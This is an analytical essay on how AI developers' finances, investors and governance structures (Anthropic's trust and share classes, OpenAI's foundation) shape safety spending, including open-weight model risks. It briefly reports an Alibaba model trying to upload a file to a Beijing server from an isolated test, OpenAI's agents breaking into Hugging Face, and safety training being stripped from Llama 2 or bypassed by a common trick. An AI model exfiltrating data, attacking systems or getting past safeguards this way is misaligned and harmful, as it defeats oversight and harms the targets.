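Customers haven't moved that quickly. Rhodium still estimates Anthropic's gross margin at about 65%, compared with 45% for DeepSeek, 26% for Z.ai and 18% for MiniMax, according to 凤凰网.

Keeping weights secret doesn't prevent imitation either. According to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), the American government accused Moonshot in July 2026 of copying an Anthropic model for Kimi K3 through distillation, which requires only a model's answers. If the accusation is right, research that Anthropic paid for ended up in a free competitor without any of its weights leaking.

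### Paying for safeguards after release

A closed developer can watch for customers who ask for help with an attack, close their accounts, and improve its filters when someone finds a way around them. An open developer can do this only for people who use its own service. If DeepSeek checked every request it received, it would still miss requests to private copies of its models and to other companies' services, which receive about 92% of customer spending on its models. Safety training doesn't solve the problem, because users can remove it. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) describes removing it from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

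Fees also make safeguards much easier for a closed developer to afford. Gertz and Kilcrease cite a range of 5–16% for safeguards' share of inference computing. If safeguards raised the cost of running a model by that much, Z.ai, which spends about 75 cents on serving each dollar of API sales, would pay another 4–12 cents, or 15–49% of its gross profit. Anthropic spends about 15 cents on each dollar of tokens it sells, so it would pay another 1–2 cents, or less than 3% of its gross profit. If Z.ai raised its prices to cover the expense, its customers could get the same model from a host without the safeguards.

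Outsiders can do some of the safety work on an open model. They can examine its internal workings, test it without the developer's permission and repeat each other's experiments. According to Stan, the Canadian developer Cohere reported in October 2026 that one of Alibaba's open models had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing while running in an isolated test. Cohere competes with Alibaba for business customers, but anyone can download the model and check Cohere's claim.

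Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions of others. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and a criminal group can change its methods in a week while a hospital can't. This objection is strongest for organisations like hospitals, which have few security engineers, whereas Hugging Face has many people who know how to use these models.

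### The commercial case for guarding weights

A closed developer has a financial reason to prevent theft of its model weights. If a model like GPT-5 brings in a gross profit of about $500m a month and will be replaced in four months, its developer can still earn $2bn from it. If a leak would cost the developer half of that, and better security would reduce the chance of a leak from 4% to 2%, the security is worth $20m to the developer. An open developer no longer has this reason once it has published the weights, although it still has to protect unreleased models and its customers' data.

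The commercial incentive to prevent theft doesn't apply to every thief. A developer would lose customers to a rival that sold access to a stolen model, but it would lose no sales if a foreign intelligence agency used the model secretly. Such agencies are also the most expensive thieves to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), written for the research institute RAND, describes 38 kinds of attack and five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to stop the most capable states. A developer that spent only as much as its profits justified would probably stay well below that level.

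The incentive to guard a model's weights also weakens with time. Once an open model can do the same work, few people would pay for access to a stolen one, so guarding the older weights has less commercial value. Theft also becomes less dangerous, because a criminal could download the open model instead.

### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Governments can test an open model before its developer publishes the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes such tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking but better than any earlier open model. According to The Decoder, it helped with attacks without objection, and its safeguards didn't stop it. Moonshot published the weights on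 27 July 2026 as planned.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for K3.1 Pro, which came out three months later. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. But its predecessor had scored only 33%, so K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement. People who download it get a much better hacking tool than they had before, though a weaker one than Moonshot could have released.

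The score probably fell so little because hacking relies on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot needs its models to have. Dangerous knowledge of biology may be easier to separate from useful abilities. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material useful for biological weapons out of the training data of small models, which took less than 1% of the training computation. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, and their other abilities didn't suffer. However, they could still use dangerous information included in a request, and a hacker can easily give a model the code of the program to attack.

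Moonshot had to remove the material before release, because it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability its developer's tests missed, and that the ability would cause $10m of harm a month. If a closed developer notices the ability and blocks it after a month, the expected harm is $1m. If the model is open and people keep using it for a year, the expected harm is $12m. Careful testing before release is therefore worth much more to the public when the weights are open, but an open developer has less income to pay for it.

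Filtering suits an open developer's budget in one respect, because its cost doesn't rise with use, whereas monitoring costs more with every request. It also can't put Moonshot's own service at a disadvantage, since every host sells the same filtered model. Moonshot gave up some sales to security firms that attack their clients' systems to find weaknesses. Other customers may not have noticed the filtering, given K3.1's high score on Terminal-Bench.

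These savings don't give Moonshot a reason to filter, because the people filtering protects aren't its customers. Pressure from governments is a likelier motive. By the end of July, the American government had accused the company of copying Claude and using banned chips, and two official institutes had found that K3 would help with attacks. Alibaba also removed data aimed at attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training data but kept data about finding and fixing flaws. Qwen4-Max is closed, so open release can't be the only reason companies spend money on filtering. Both companies also want foreign business customers at a time when Chinese models are under suspicion.

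### How far open models trail in hacking

Epoch AI estimated on 16 October 2026, a week before K3.1 Pro came out, that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capability. The best open model at the time was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored about as well as the best closed model had half a year earlier.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reached a similar figure by a different method, comparing GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, with older versions of Claude. GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, released in February, on short, narrow tasks, and like Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on longer attacks against simulated networks. AISI therefore estimated that GLM-5.2 lagged closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it was released,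 but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

Open models are thus further behind in hacking than in general ability, where the average lag is four months. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, those answers would have included few working attacks, because Claude refuses many requests for them. Anthropic's filters would then have limited what K3 could learn, as well as what customers could do with Claude.

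The lag also limits how long a closed developer's safeguards can protect the public. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, an open model with the same abilities would be expected in October or November. It may take longer, since AISI counts Mythos among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has measured. But Anthropic can't extend the delay by spending more on its own filters. According to The Next Web, the American government's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release doesn't cover open models so far, so officials are reviewing only models that developers could still withdraw after release.

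## How investors and parent companies affect safety budgets

Moonshot and Z.ai earn little from the models they give away, but investors or a parent company can pay for a developer's safety work, as they do for much of the industry's research. Each kind of funder wants something different in return, which affects how much safety spending it will tolerate.

| Source of capital | What it wants | How it could raise safety spending | How it could lower it |
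|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investors | A stake that multiplies in value within about ten years | Paying for research years before there are sales | Pressing for growth before the next funding round |
| Donors | Progress on a cause | Paying for work that has no buyer | Giving too little, so that the developer turns to investors |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Larger orders and a rising share price | Providing computing that safety researchers can use | Tying money to revenue targets |
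| A parent with other income | Better products of its own | Covering losses | Moving safety staff to products |
| Public shareholders | Growing profits | Demanding information about risks | Selling after a bad quarter |

### Venture investors and donors

Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail and a few to make up the losses. They can lose only what they put in, so they care more about how large a success could become than about avoiding failure. This makes them impatient with delays but willing to fund a company without sales if the possible payoff is big enough. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $1bn in 2024 and another $2bn in 2025 without a product. It promised that its work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Outsiders can't see how much of the money goes to safety, and the investors will eventually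 want a return.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares Anthropic's promise to hold back dangerous models with the company's valuation. Anthropic made the promise when it was worth about $4bn, still had it at $183bn in September 2025, and gave up the binding version at $380bn in early 2026. This would fit growing pressure from investors, but the valuation rose the whole time, so a policy change in 2026 would have followed a rise whatever its cause. Investors in the $380bn round had also already committed their money when Anthropic published its new policy. *anthropic has solved alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's demands in the same week. If investors' money had decided everything, Anthropic would probably have given in to the Pentagon too.

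OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and received about $130m from donors. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it $30m and got a seat on its board, hoping to influence its work on safety. By 2019 OpenAI needed far more than donors were offering, so it set up a for-profit arm and took $1bn from Microsoft. In 2025 OpenAI was spending as much as Open Philanthropy's entire grant about every eight hours.

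Some of Anthropic's early investors were close to being donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, led its first round in 2021. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder also gave money to AI safety, invested $500m a year later. When FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold the stake, much of it to an Abu Dhabi state fund, for about $1.3bn. Even if an investor cares about safety, whoever later buys the shares may not share that concern.

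Donors now have more influence through outside groups such as METR, and Anthropic's success may increase these groups' budgets. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic recorded $2bn for matching employees' donations, about eight times the rough estimate of its spending on safety computing in the second quarter. But employees can choose causes other than AI safety, and charities that hold Anthropic's shares have a financial interest in its growth.

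### Suppliers that own shares

Amazon and Google own 28% of Anthropic, rent it chips, resell its models and sell their own AI, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Seven suppliers (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC) bought another $26bn of shares when Anthropic went public in November.

Suppose a cloud company invests $5bn in a developer, which spends it all on renting the cloud company's computers. If the cloud company's gross margin is 40%, it gets $2bn back as gross profit and still owns the shares. If the developer paused its research, the cloud company would lose some of that profit and its shares would fall in value. But it earns the same whether a chip runs safety tests or trains the next model, so it has little reason to object to safety research that uses more chips.

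Suppliers can also put pressure on a developer through contracts. Google can make $30bn of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A delayed release could then cost Anthropic funding as well as sales. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to missing them. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42bn of notes instead of chip rent. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. At that rate, $1bn of unpaid rent would become about $1.56bn in five years.

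Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own customers through cloud marketplaces. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). PitchBook (2026) warns that Anthropic would lose both revenue and funding if Amazon or Google pulled back. The three companies also depend on Anthropic, which has promised them at least $276bn.

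Microsoft is the clearest case of an investor that is also a supplier weakening a safeguard. In late 2022, it tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The New York Times reported the test in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. Microsoft wanted the model for its own product, so it had a stronger reason to hurry than an investor that only held shares.

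By contrast, Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026 even though Amazon and Google could have earned more from a general release. They either didn't object or couldn't prevent the restriction. It would have been a harder test if the restriction had left the chips they rent to Anthropic idle, but Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so the chips stayed busy.

### Parents with other income

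Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014 and paid for its research for years. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477m, and its parent wrote off £1.1bn of DeepMind's debts. This support let DeepMind employ safety researchers long before it had a chatbot to sell. Google became less patient after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab and relied on the combined group for its products. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Google's parent had made a profit of about $100bn the year before, so lack of money can't explain why the report was late.

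Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, even though it made $39bn in profit that year. It moved most of the members to teams working on generative AI. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI, but they now worked for managers who had to ship products.

A parent company's money lets a developer spend more on safety, but only if someone in charge wants to. DeepSeek's founder could have spent his hedge fund's money on safety without asking any outside investor. Yet in September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safety training, while the American models tested complied with 8%. CAISI is part of the US government, which sees China as a rival, but the gap is too large for bias to be a likely explanation.

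Parent companies' spare cash is also shrinking. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would soon exceed the cash from their operations. Axios reported that Google had announced plans to raise $80bn for AI. A parent that needs outside money for its data centres has to satisfy those funders too, which makes it more like OpenAI or Anthropic.

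### Anthropic's cash and its commitments

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company received about $91.6bn from the public offering, before fees (Anthropic, 2026), on top of the $26bn from its suppliers. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5tn, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

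At the end of June, the company held $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments and had raised $141.1bn since it began (Parekh 2026, *AI*). It had also promised to spend about $800bn on computing. Its amended S-1 reported higher total commitments of $895.4bn, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash, short-term investments and unused credit, 30 September 2026 | $146.6bn |
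| Raised in November, before fees | $117.6bn |
| Total spending commitments | $895.4bn |
| Due in the year to September 2027 | $69.8bn |
| Due by the end of 2030 | Nearly half, or about $440bn |
| Conditional, or open to cancellation | $213.8bn |

Anthropic can easily pay the first year's bill, but later bills are larger. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) implies that about $440bn falls due by the end of 2030. If so, about $370bn of it falls due in the 39 months after September 2027, an average of about $114bn a year. Anthropic's run-rate revenue in October was about $80bn.

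Suppose Anthropic's revenue levelled off at $80bn a year and its costs other than computing stayed at about $23bn, their third-quarter level without the donation charge. It would lose about $12bn in the first year and $57bn a year after that. Without the money it raised in November, it would run out of cash early in 2030. With that money, it would have about $70bn left at the end of 2030, but more than half of its commitments would remain. A company can therefore have enough cash for years and still need its revenue to grow quickly.

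Anthropic's November share sale should have made safety work easier to afford, because shareholders can't demand their money back and the company can survive a slow year or two. But Anthropic may use the money to make larger commitments. Its investors also paid a price based on expectations of rapid growth, but Anthropic expects growth to slow, perhaps significantly.

Some of the commitments are firmer than others. Anthropic owes the $276bn to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the computers, but it pays only as those companies deliver them, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Some other suppliers still have to borrow the money to build what they promised. Cape Fear Advisors calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) that only $4.3bn of the conditional or cancellable spending falls due in the first year.

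Fixed spending commitments have mixed effects on safety. A month's delay costs more when the company must keep paying its bills in the meantime. But once Anthropic has paid for a computer, using it for safety research costs only what it could have earned elsewhere. If customers left, safety researchers could use the idle computers almost for free, though Anthropic would also have less money to pay the researchers.

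OpenAI has made larger promises relative to its revenue than Anthropic has. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4tn over eight years, roughly 70 times its run-rate revenue at the time. Three months later, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600bn of spending on computing by 2030. That would be 15 times its September 2026 run-rate revenue, compared with 11 times for Anthropic's commitments. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure is a spending plan, while Anthropic's is a total of contracts and leases. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also raising at least $30bn to fund itself until it can go public in 2027. OpenAI's instruction to staff to put short-term revenue first is consistent with this financial pressure, but the effect on its safety budget is unknown.

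### What public shareholders can see

According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, briefly valued the company at more than $2tn, and fell back to about $95 the same afternoon. Many employees own shares, so such swings affect their own wealth. A fall in the share price also makes it more expensive to raise money by selling more shares.

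Quarterly reports can make safety look like a pure cost. If Anthropic had spent another $1bn on safety in the third quarter, its operating loss would have grown from $567m to almost $1.6bn. Shareholders would have seen the larger loss but not any accidents the spending prevented. Some shareholders may already value the company less because of its legal duty to weigh the public's interests against their own.

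Going public also forces a company to reveal information it might have kept private. Cape Fear Advisors reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who violated its usage policy supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7–2.3bn, about twice the operating profit of its only profitable quarter, so stricter enforcement could be expensive. Rijo reports that on 2 November Anthropic also warned investors it might "imminently meet" the threshold its safety policy sets for research greatly accelerated by AI. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold.

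Anthropic's S-1 has about 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The length reveals little about safety spending, because securities law requires companies to disclose risks to investors. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI companies should also have to publish a document on the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to look like a normal company. Anthropic had a reason to do so, since a promise to give up profit might have lowered the share price.

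The other listed developers disclose even less about their safety budgets. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 pages of its filing to risks, compared with Anthropic's 93, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX also makes rockets and satellites, so many of those pages concern other dangers. The cost breakdowns for Z.ai and MiniMax have no line for safety. Both companies promised in 2024 to publish safety policies, but neither was among the twelve developers, including xAI, whose policies Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025.

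### Harms larger than the company

Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but nobody can make them pay the company's debts. This rule, limited liability, lets companies raise money from millions of strangers. It also means a company has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times its value or a hundred times. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986, because a court can't collect more than the defendant has.

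Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of a $5tn disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Society gains half a percent of $5tn, or $25bn in expected value. A developer worth $1tn can lose at most $1tn, so the measure saves it at most $5bn. If the measure costs between $5bn and $25bn, society should want it but the developer should reject it.

| Value of the company | Most it would save | Worth paying $10bn? |
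|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $50m | No |
| $1tn | $5bn | No |
| $1.5tn (Anthropic at its offer price) | $7.5bn | No |
| $4tn (Alphabet in January 2026) | $20bn | Yes |

A rich parent company has more reason to prevent disasters than a start-up with an equally dangerous model, because it has more assets to lose. This incentive is weaker if the parent keeps its AI business in a separate company. The parent is then a shareholder, and limited liability may protect the group's other assets.

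These are upper limits, because the developer would save less if a court might not hold it responsible or if the disaster left part of its business intact. Insurance may not fill the gap either. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Shareholders who own many companies should want more safety spending than those who own only the developer. Suppose half of the $5tn damage fell on listed companies. An index fund that owned 1% of every listed company would pay $100m of the measure's cost and save $125m. An investor that owned 1% of the developer and nothing else would pay the same $100m but save at most $50m. Axios expects most institutional investors to hold a broad mix of the big AI companies, so many of Anthropic's new shareholders may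 have a financial reason to want more safety than the company does. They have little power to require it, because the founders control most of the votes.

### Why a developer might pay anyway

In the example, the developer worth $1tn needs another $5bn of benefit, only 0.5% of its value, to justify the measure's cost. A benefit that is certain also counts in full, while the developer counts only half a percent of the loss from the disaster.

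Reputation could make up the difference if customers left a developer they thought reckless. This works best for small accidents, because the $1tn in the example already includes the company's reputation. Customers may also be more forgiving than this argument assumes, since OpenAI's revenue kept growing after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Developers share part of their reputation. Anthropic tells investors that a serious incident at any leading developer could harm its own business, so each company bears some of the cost of the others' carelessness.

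Staff can put pressure on a developer by leaving, since top researchers are expensive to replace, or by contradicting it in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has personally estimated the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. The State of AI argues that repeating this estimate in Anthropic's prospectus would help the company's opponents in court, while playing the risk down would leave a senior employee on record disagreeing. But staff pressure raises safety spending only if staff want safety, and they also own shares. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned, shortly before many of them expected to sell shares at a valuation of $86bn.

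Founders may care about more than the value of their shares. Limited liability won't protect them from a disaster that kills everyone, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But founders who care about safety may still take large risks. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, yet he runs a company that builds it. This is consistent if he believes the world is safer with Anthropic in the race than without it. A founder who believes that will fund safety until doing so threatens the company's place among the leaders.

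A government can make recklessness expensive by shutting a developer down. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, and it didn't allow them back until 1 July. At its October run-rate, Anthropic takes in about $220m a day. At its offer price, Anthropic needs another $2.5bn of benefit to justify the $10bn measure, so avoiding a complete twelve-day shutdown would be enough. Fixed commitments strengthen the motive to avoid a shutdown, because computing bills continue when revenue stops.

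Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter that included most of the suspension, so losing two models for less than three weeks did little visible damage. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also notes that the order withdrew models already on sale, whereas a pause for safety would stop a company from building the next one. Fear of a shutdown improves safety only if officials shut down the developers that take the most risk. The Pentagon has punished Anthropic for keeping limits on its models, so a developer that mainly wants to avoid trouble with the government might remove some safeguards.

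## Whether legal structure protects safety spending

A founder who pays for safety work today may change priorities, retire or be outvoted. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to guard against this through their legal structures. Each is a public benefit corporation, and each lets a separate body with a duty to the company's mission choose directors. This structure can protect a safety budget only if that body has the power to overrule the executives and is willing to use it.

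### What directors may and must do

Most large American companies are registered in Delaware, where directors of an ordinary company may spend money on safety if they can argue that shareholders will eventually benefit. Courts rarely question such judgements unless the directors admit to another aim. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at the classified-advertising site Craigslist, whose directors wanted to preserve its community culture but couldn't show that this served shareholders.

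Directors of a public benefit corporation can openly pursue aims other than shareholder returns. Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Courts accept the balance if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve.

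A $10bn safety measure might save a $1tn developer at most $5bn but save society $25bn. The directors may buy it because they can consider the benefit to everyone else. They may also refuse, because it would cost shareholders at least $5bn net and might weaken a company they think the world needs. A court would probably accept either decision, so the law permits the spending but does not require it.

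Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need to hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2m if that is less. Before Anthropic went public, it was worth $965bn, so a lawsuit would have required a stake of about $19bn. Now 24,000 shares are enough at the offer price. But shareholders can sue over too much safety spending as well as too little, and people whom the company harms can't sue under this rule.

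A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the designation by May 2024, CNBC reported. In Delaware, the board and a majority of shareholders' votes must approve the change. At Anthropic, either the founders or the directors chosen by its trust could therefore block it.

### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of shares

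Anthropic has five classes of shares, only one of which was for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The S-1 filing separates the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
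| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors, one of them subject to an additional approval, and the general vote elects the other three. The founders can fill those three seats by themselves because they hold 50.1% of the general vote, and selling more Class A shares won't reduce that percentage. They need a special share for this because they own little of the company. Dario Amodei's stake is about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before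 the IPO*.

The trust can't set a safety budget. The S-1 gives it no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Trustees who thought Anthropic was spending too little on safety could advise the board or replace some of the four directors the trust elects. The new directors could then order the chief executive to spend more, or dismiss him.

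Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Before the IPO, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust's role, a power that Fortune (2026) called a "kill switch". The new structure therefore gives outside investors less influence over the trust and insiders more. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes generally follow those of Class A shareholders, so public shareholders have the most influence when the founders are divided.

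Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms when the founders' share lapses. Shareholders would then need several elections to replace all the directors they can vote on.

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors for one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. They must give advance notice to a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

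Outsiders have had little chance to check the trust's rules. Four days before the S-1 appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust's terms were still undisclosed. The trust also went about five months without the board majority it was entitled to, because it left a seat empty after Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the seat was still vacant in early October. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei could break a tie.

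### How OpenAI's board lost

OpenAI's nonprofit board had more direct power in 2023 than Anthropic's trust has now. It controlled the for-profit company, owed its duty to the mission, and could dismiss the chief executive itself. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff, nearly all of whom threatened to leave. Altman returned within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

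An independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not concern about safety, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous model. It does show that a legal right gives a board little power when others control what the company needs. The directors had the votes, but the staff could take their knowledge elsewhere, and Microsoft owned the computers. The directors also gave the staff few reasons for their decision. A board that could point to a specific danger might have kept more support.

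The dismissal also put the board's powers at risk. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* says the dismissal started the company's effort to restructure. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to let the commercial company run itself, leaving the nonprofit to fund causes such as health and education.

### The conditions of October 2025

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge that plan because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After negotiating with both offices, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls.

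The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets a stricter duty for OpenAI's directors than Anthropic's directors have. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The memorandum also describes who can intervene. Not For Private Gain, a group that had opposed the original plan, explains some of the limits in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

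| Who | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's board | Appoints and can remove the company's directors | Most of its members also sit on the company's board |
| Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's risk limits | The document defining its powers is not public |
| Chief executive | Decides whether a model is safe enough to release | The committee can intervene |
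| Shareholders | Can remove directors by a two-thirds vote | At most a third of the board in any 12 months, and the Foundation appoints the replacements |
| California's attorney general | Gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or mission, and can go to court | Supervises the Foundation, not the whole business |

Shareholders would struggle to remove a director whom the Foundation supported. If the Foundation voted its 26% of the shares against removal, holders of 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote in favour to reach two-thirds of the total.

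The Foundation may still hesitate to use its powers. At first, nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board, so they would have been overruling themselves. OpenAI has since met a requirement that at least two Foundation directors not serve on both boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, as does the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Both can observe the company's board but can't vote there.

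The Foundation also has a financial interest in growth. Its OpenAI shares were worth about $130bn at the restructuring, so a delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost it $1.3bn. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this financial interest could bias the safety committee towards speed.

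The memorandum sets no minimum for safety spending. A director who must consider only the mission could still reject the $10bn measure by arguing that OpenAI would lose its lead and that the mission depends on that lead. The stricter duty rules out shareholder losses as a reason, but directors can still cite the need to stay ahead, which is already the reason developers give most often for moving fast.

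The conditions could also change. An expert quoted by Fortune wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement to make it easier to go public. California's attorney general would have to consent, but that is an elected office, and a successor might be more willing.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit board's dismissal of Sam Altman is a counterexample, but the reversal of that decision supports Weissman's point.

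### The argument that only profit-maximizers survive

Some sceptics think that the details of these structures hardly matter. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Leading AI models cost more than anyone except profit-seeking investors and suppliers will pay.
2. Those funders will abandon a developer that seems likely to hold back profitable models.
3. Researchers will follow the money and the computers to a rival.
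4. A developer that holds back will therefore fall behind, and the ones that remain at the frontier will act like profit-maximizers whatever their charters require.

On this view, a trust or a nonprofit board survives only because it hasn't yet interfered with the business. The argument implies that developers won't pay for safety beyond what is profitable. They may still do some safety work, since much of it also improves their products.

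Both companies' histories support the first premise. Donors couldn't pay for OpenAI's research even in 2019, and Anthropic has since committed about $900bn, nearly all of it to computing. OpenAI's crisis supports the second and third premises, though it is only one case and the dispute wasn't about safety.

Anthropic's IPO is evidence against the second premise. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked existing shareholders to give the founders control. New investors then bought shares at a valuation of about $1.5tn, even though they can't outvote the founders and the directors may legally put other people's interests ahead of theirs. Axios had suggested that the company's legal form could lead some investors to value the shares less, but any discount was small enough for Anthropic to raise more than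 $90bn from the public. Investors may have accepted the structure because they expect it never to cost them much, which is what the sceptics would predict.

### When developers accepted a cost

Anthropic's decision about who could use its Mythos model is the best test of whether funders leave. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it gave access to about 50 organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software, and offered them up to $100m in free use.

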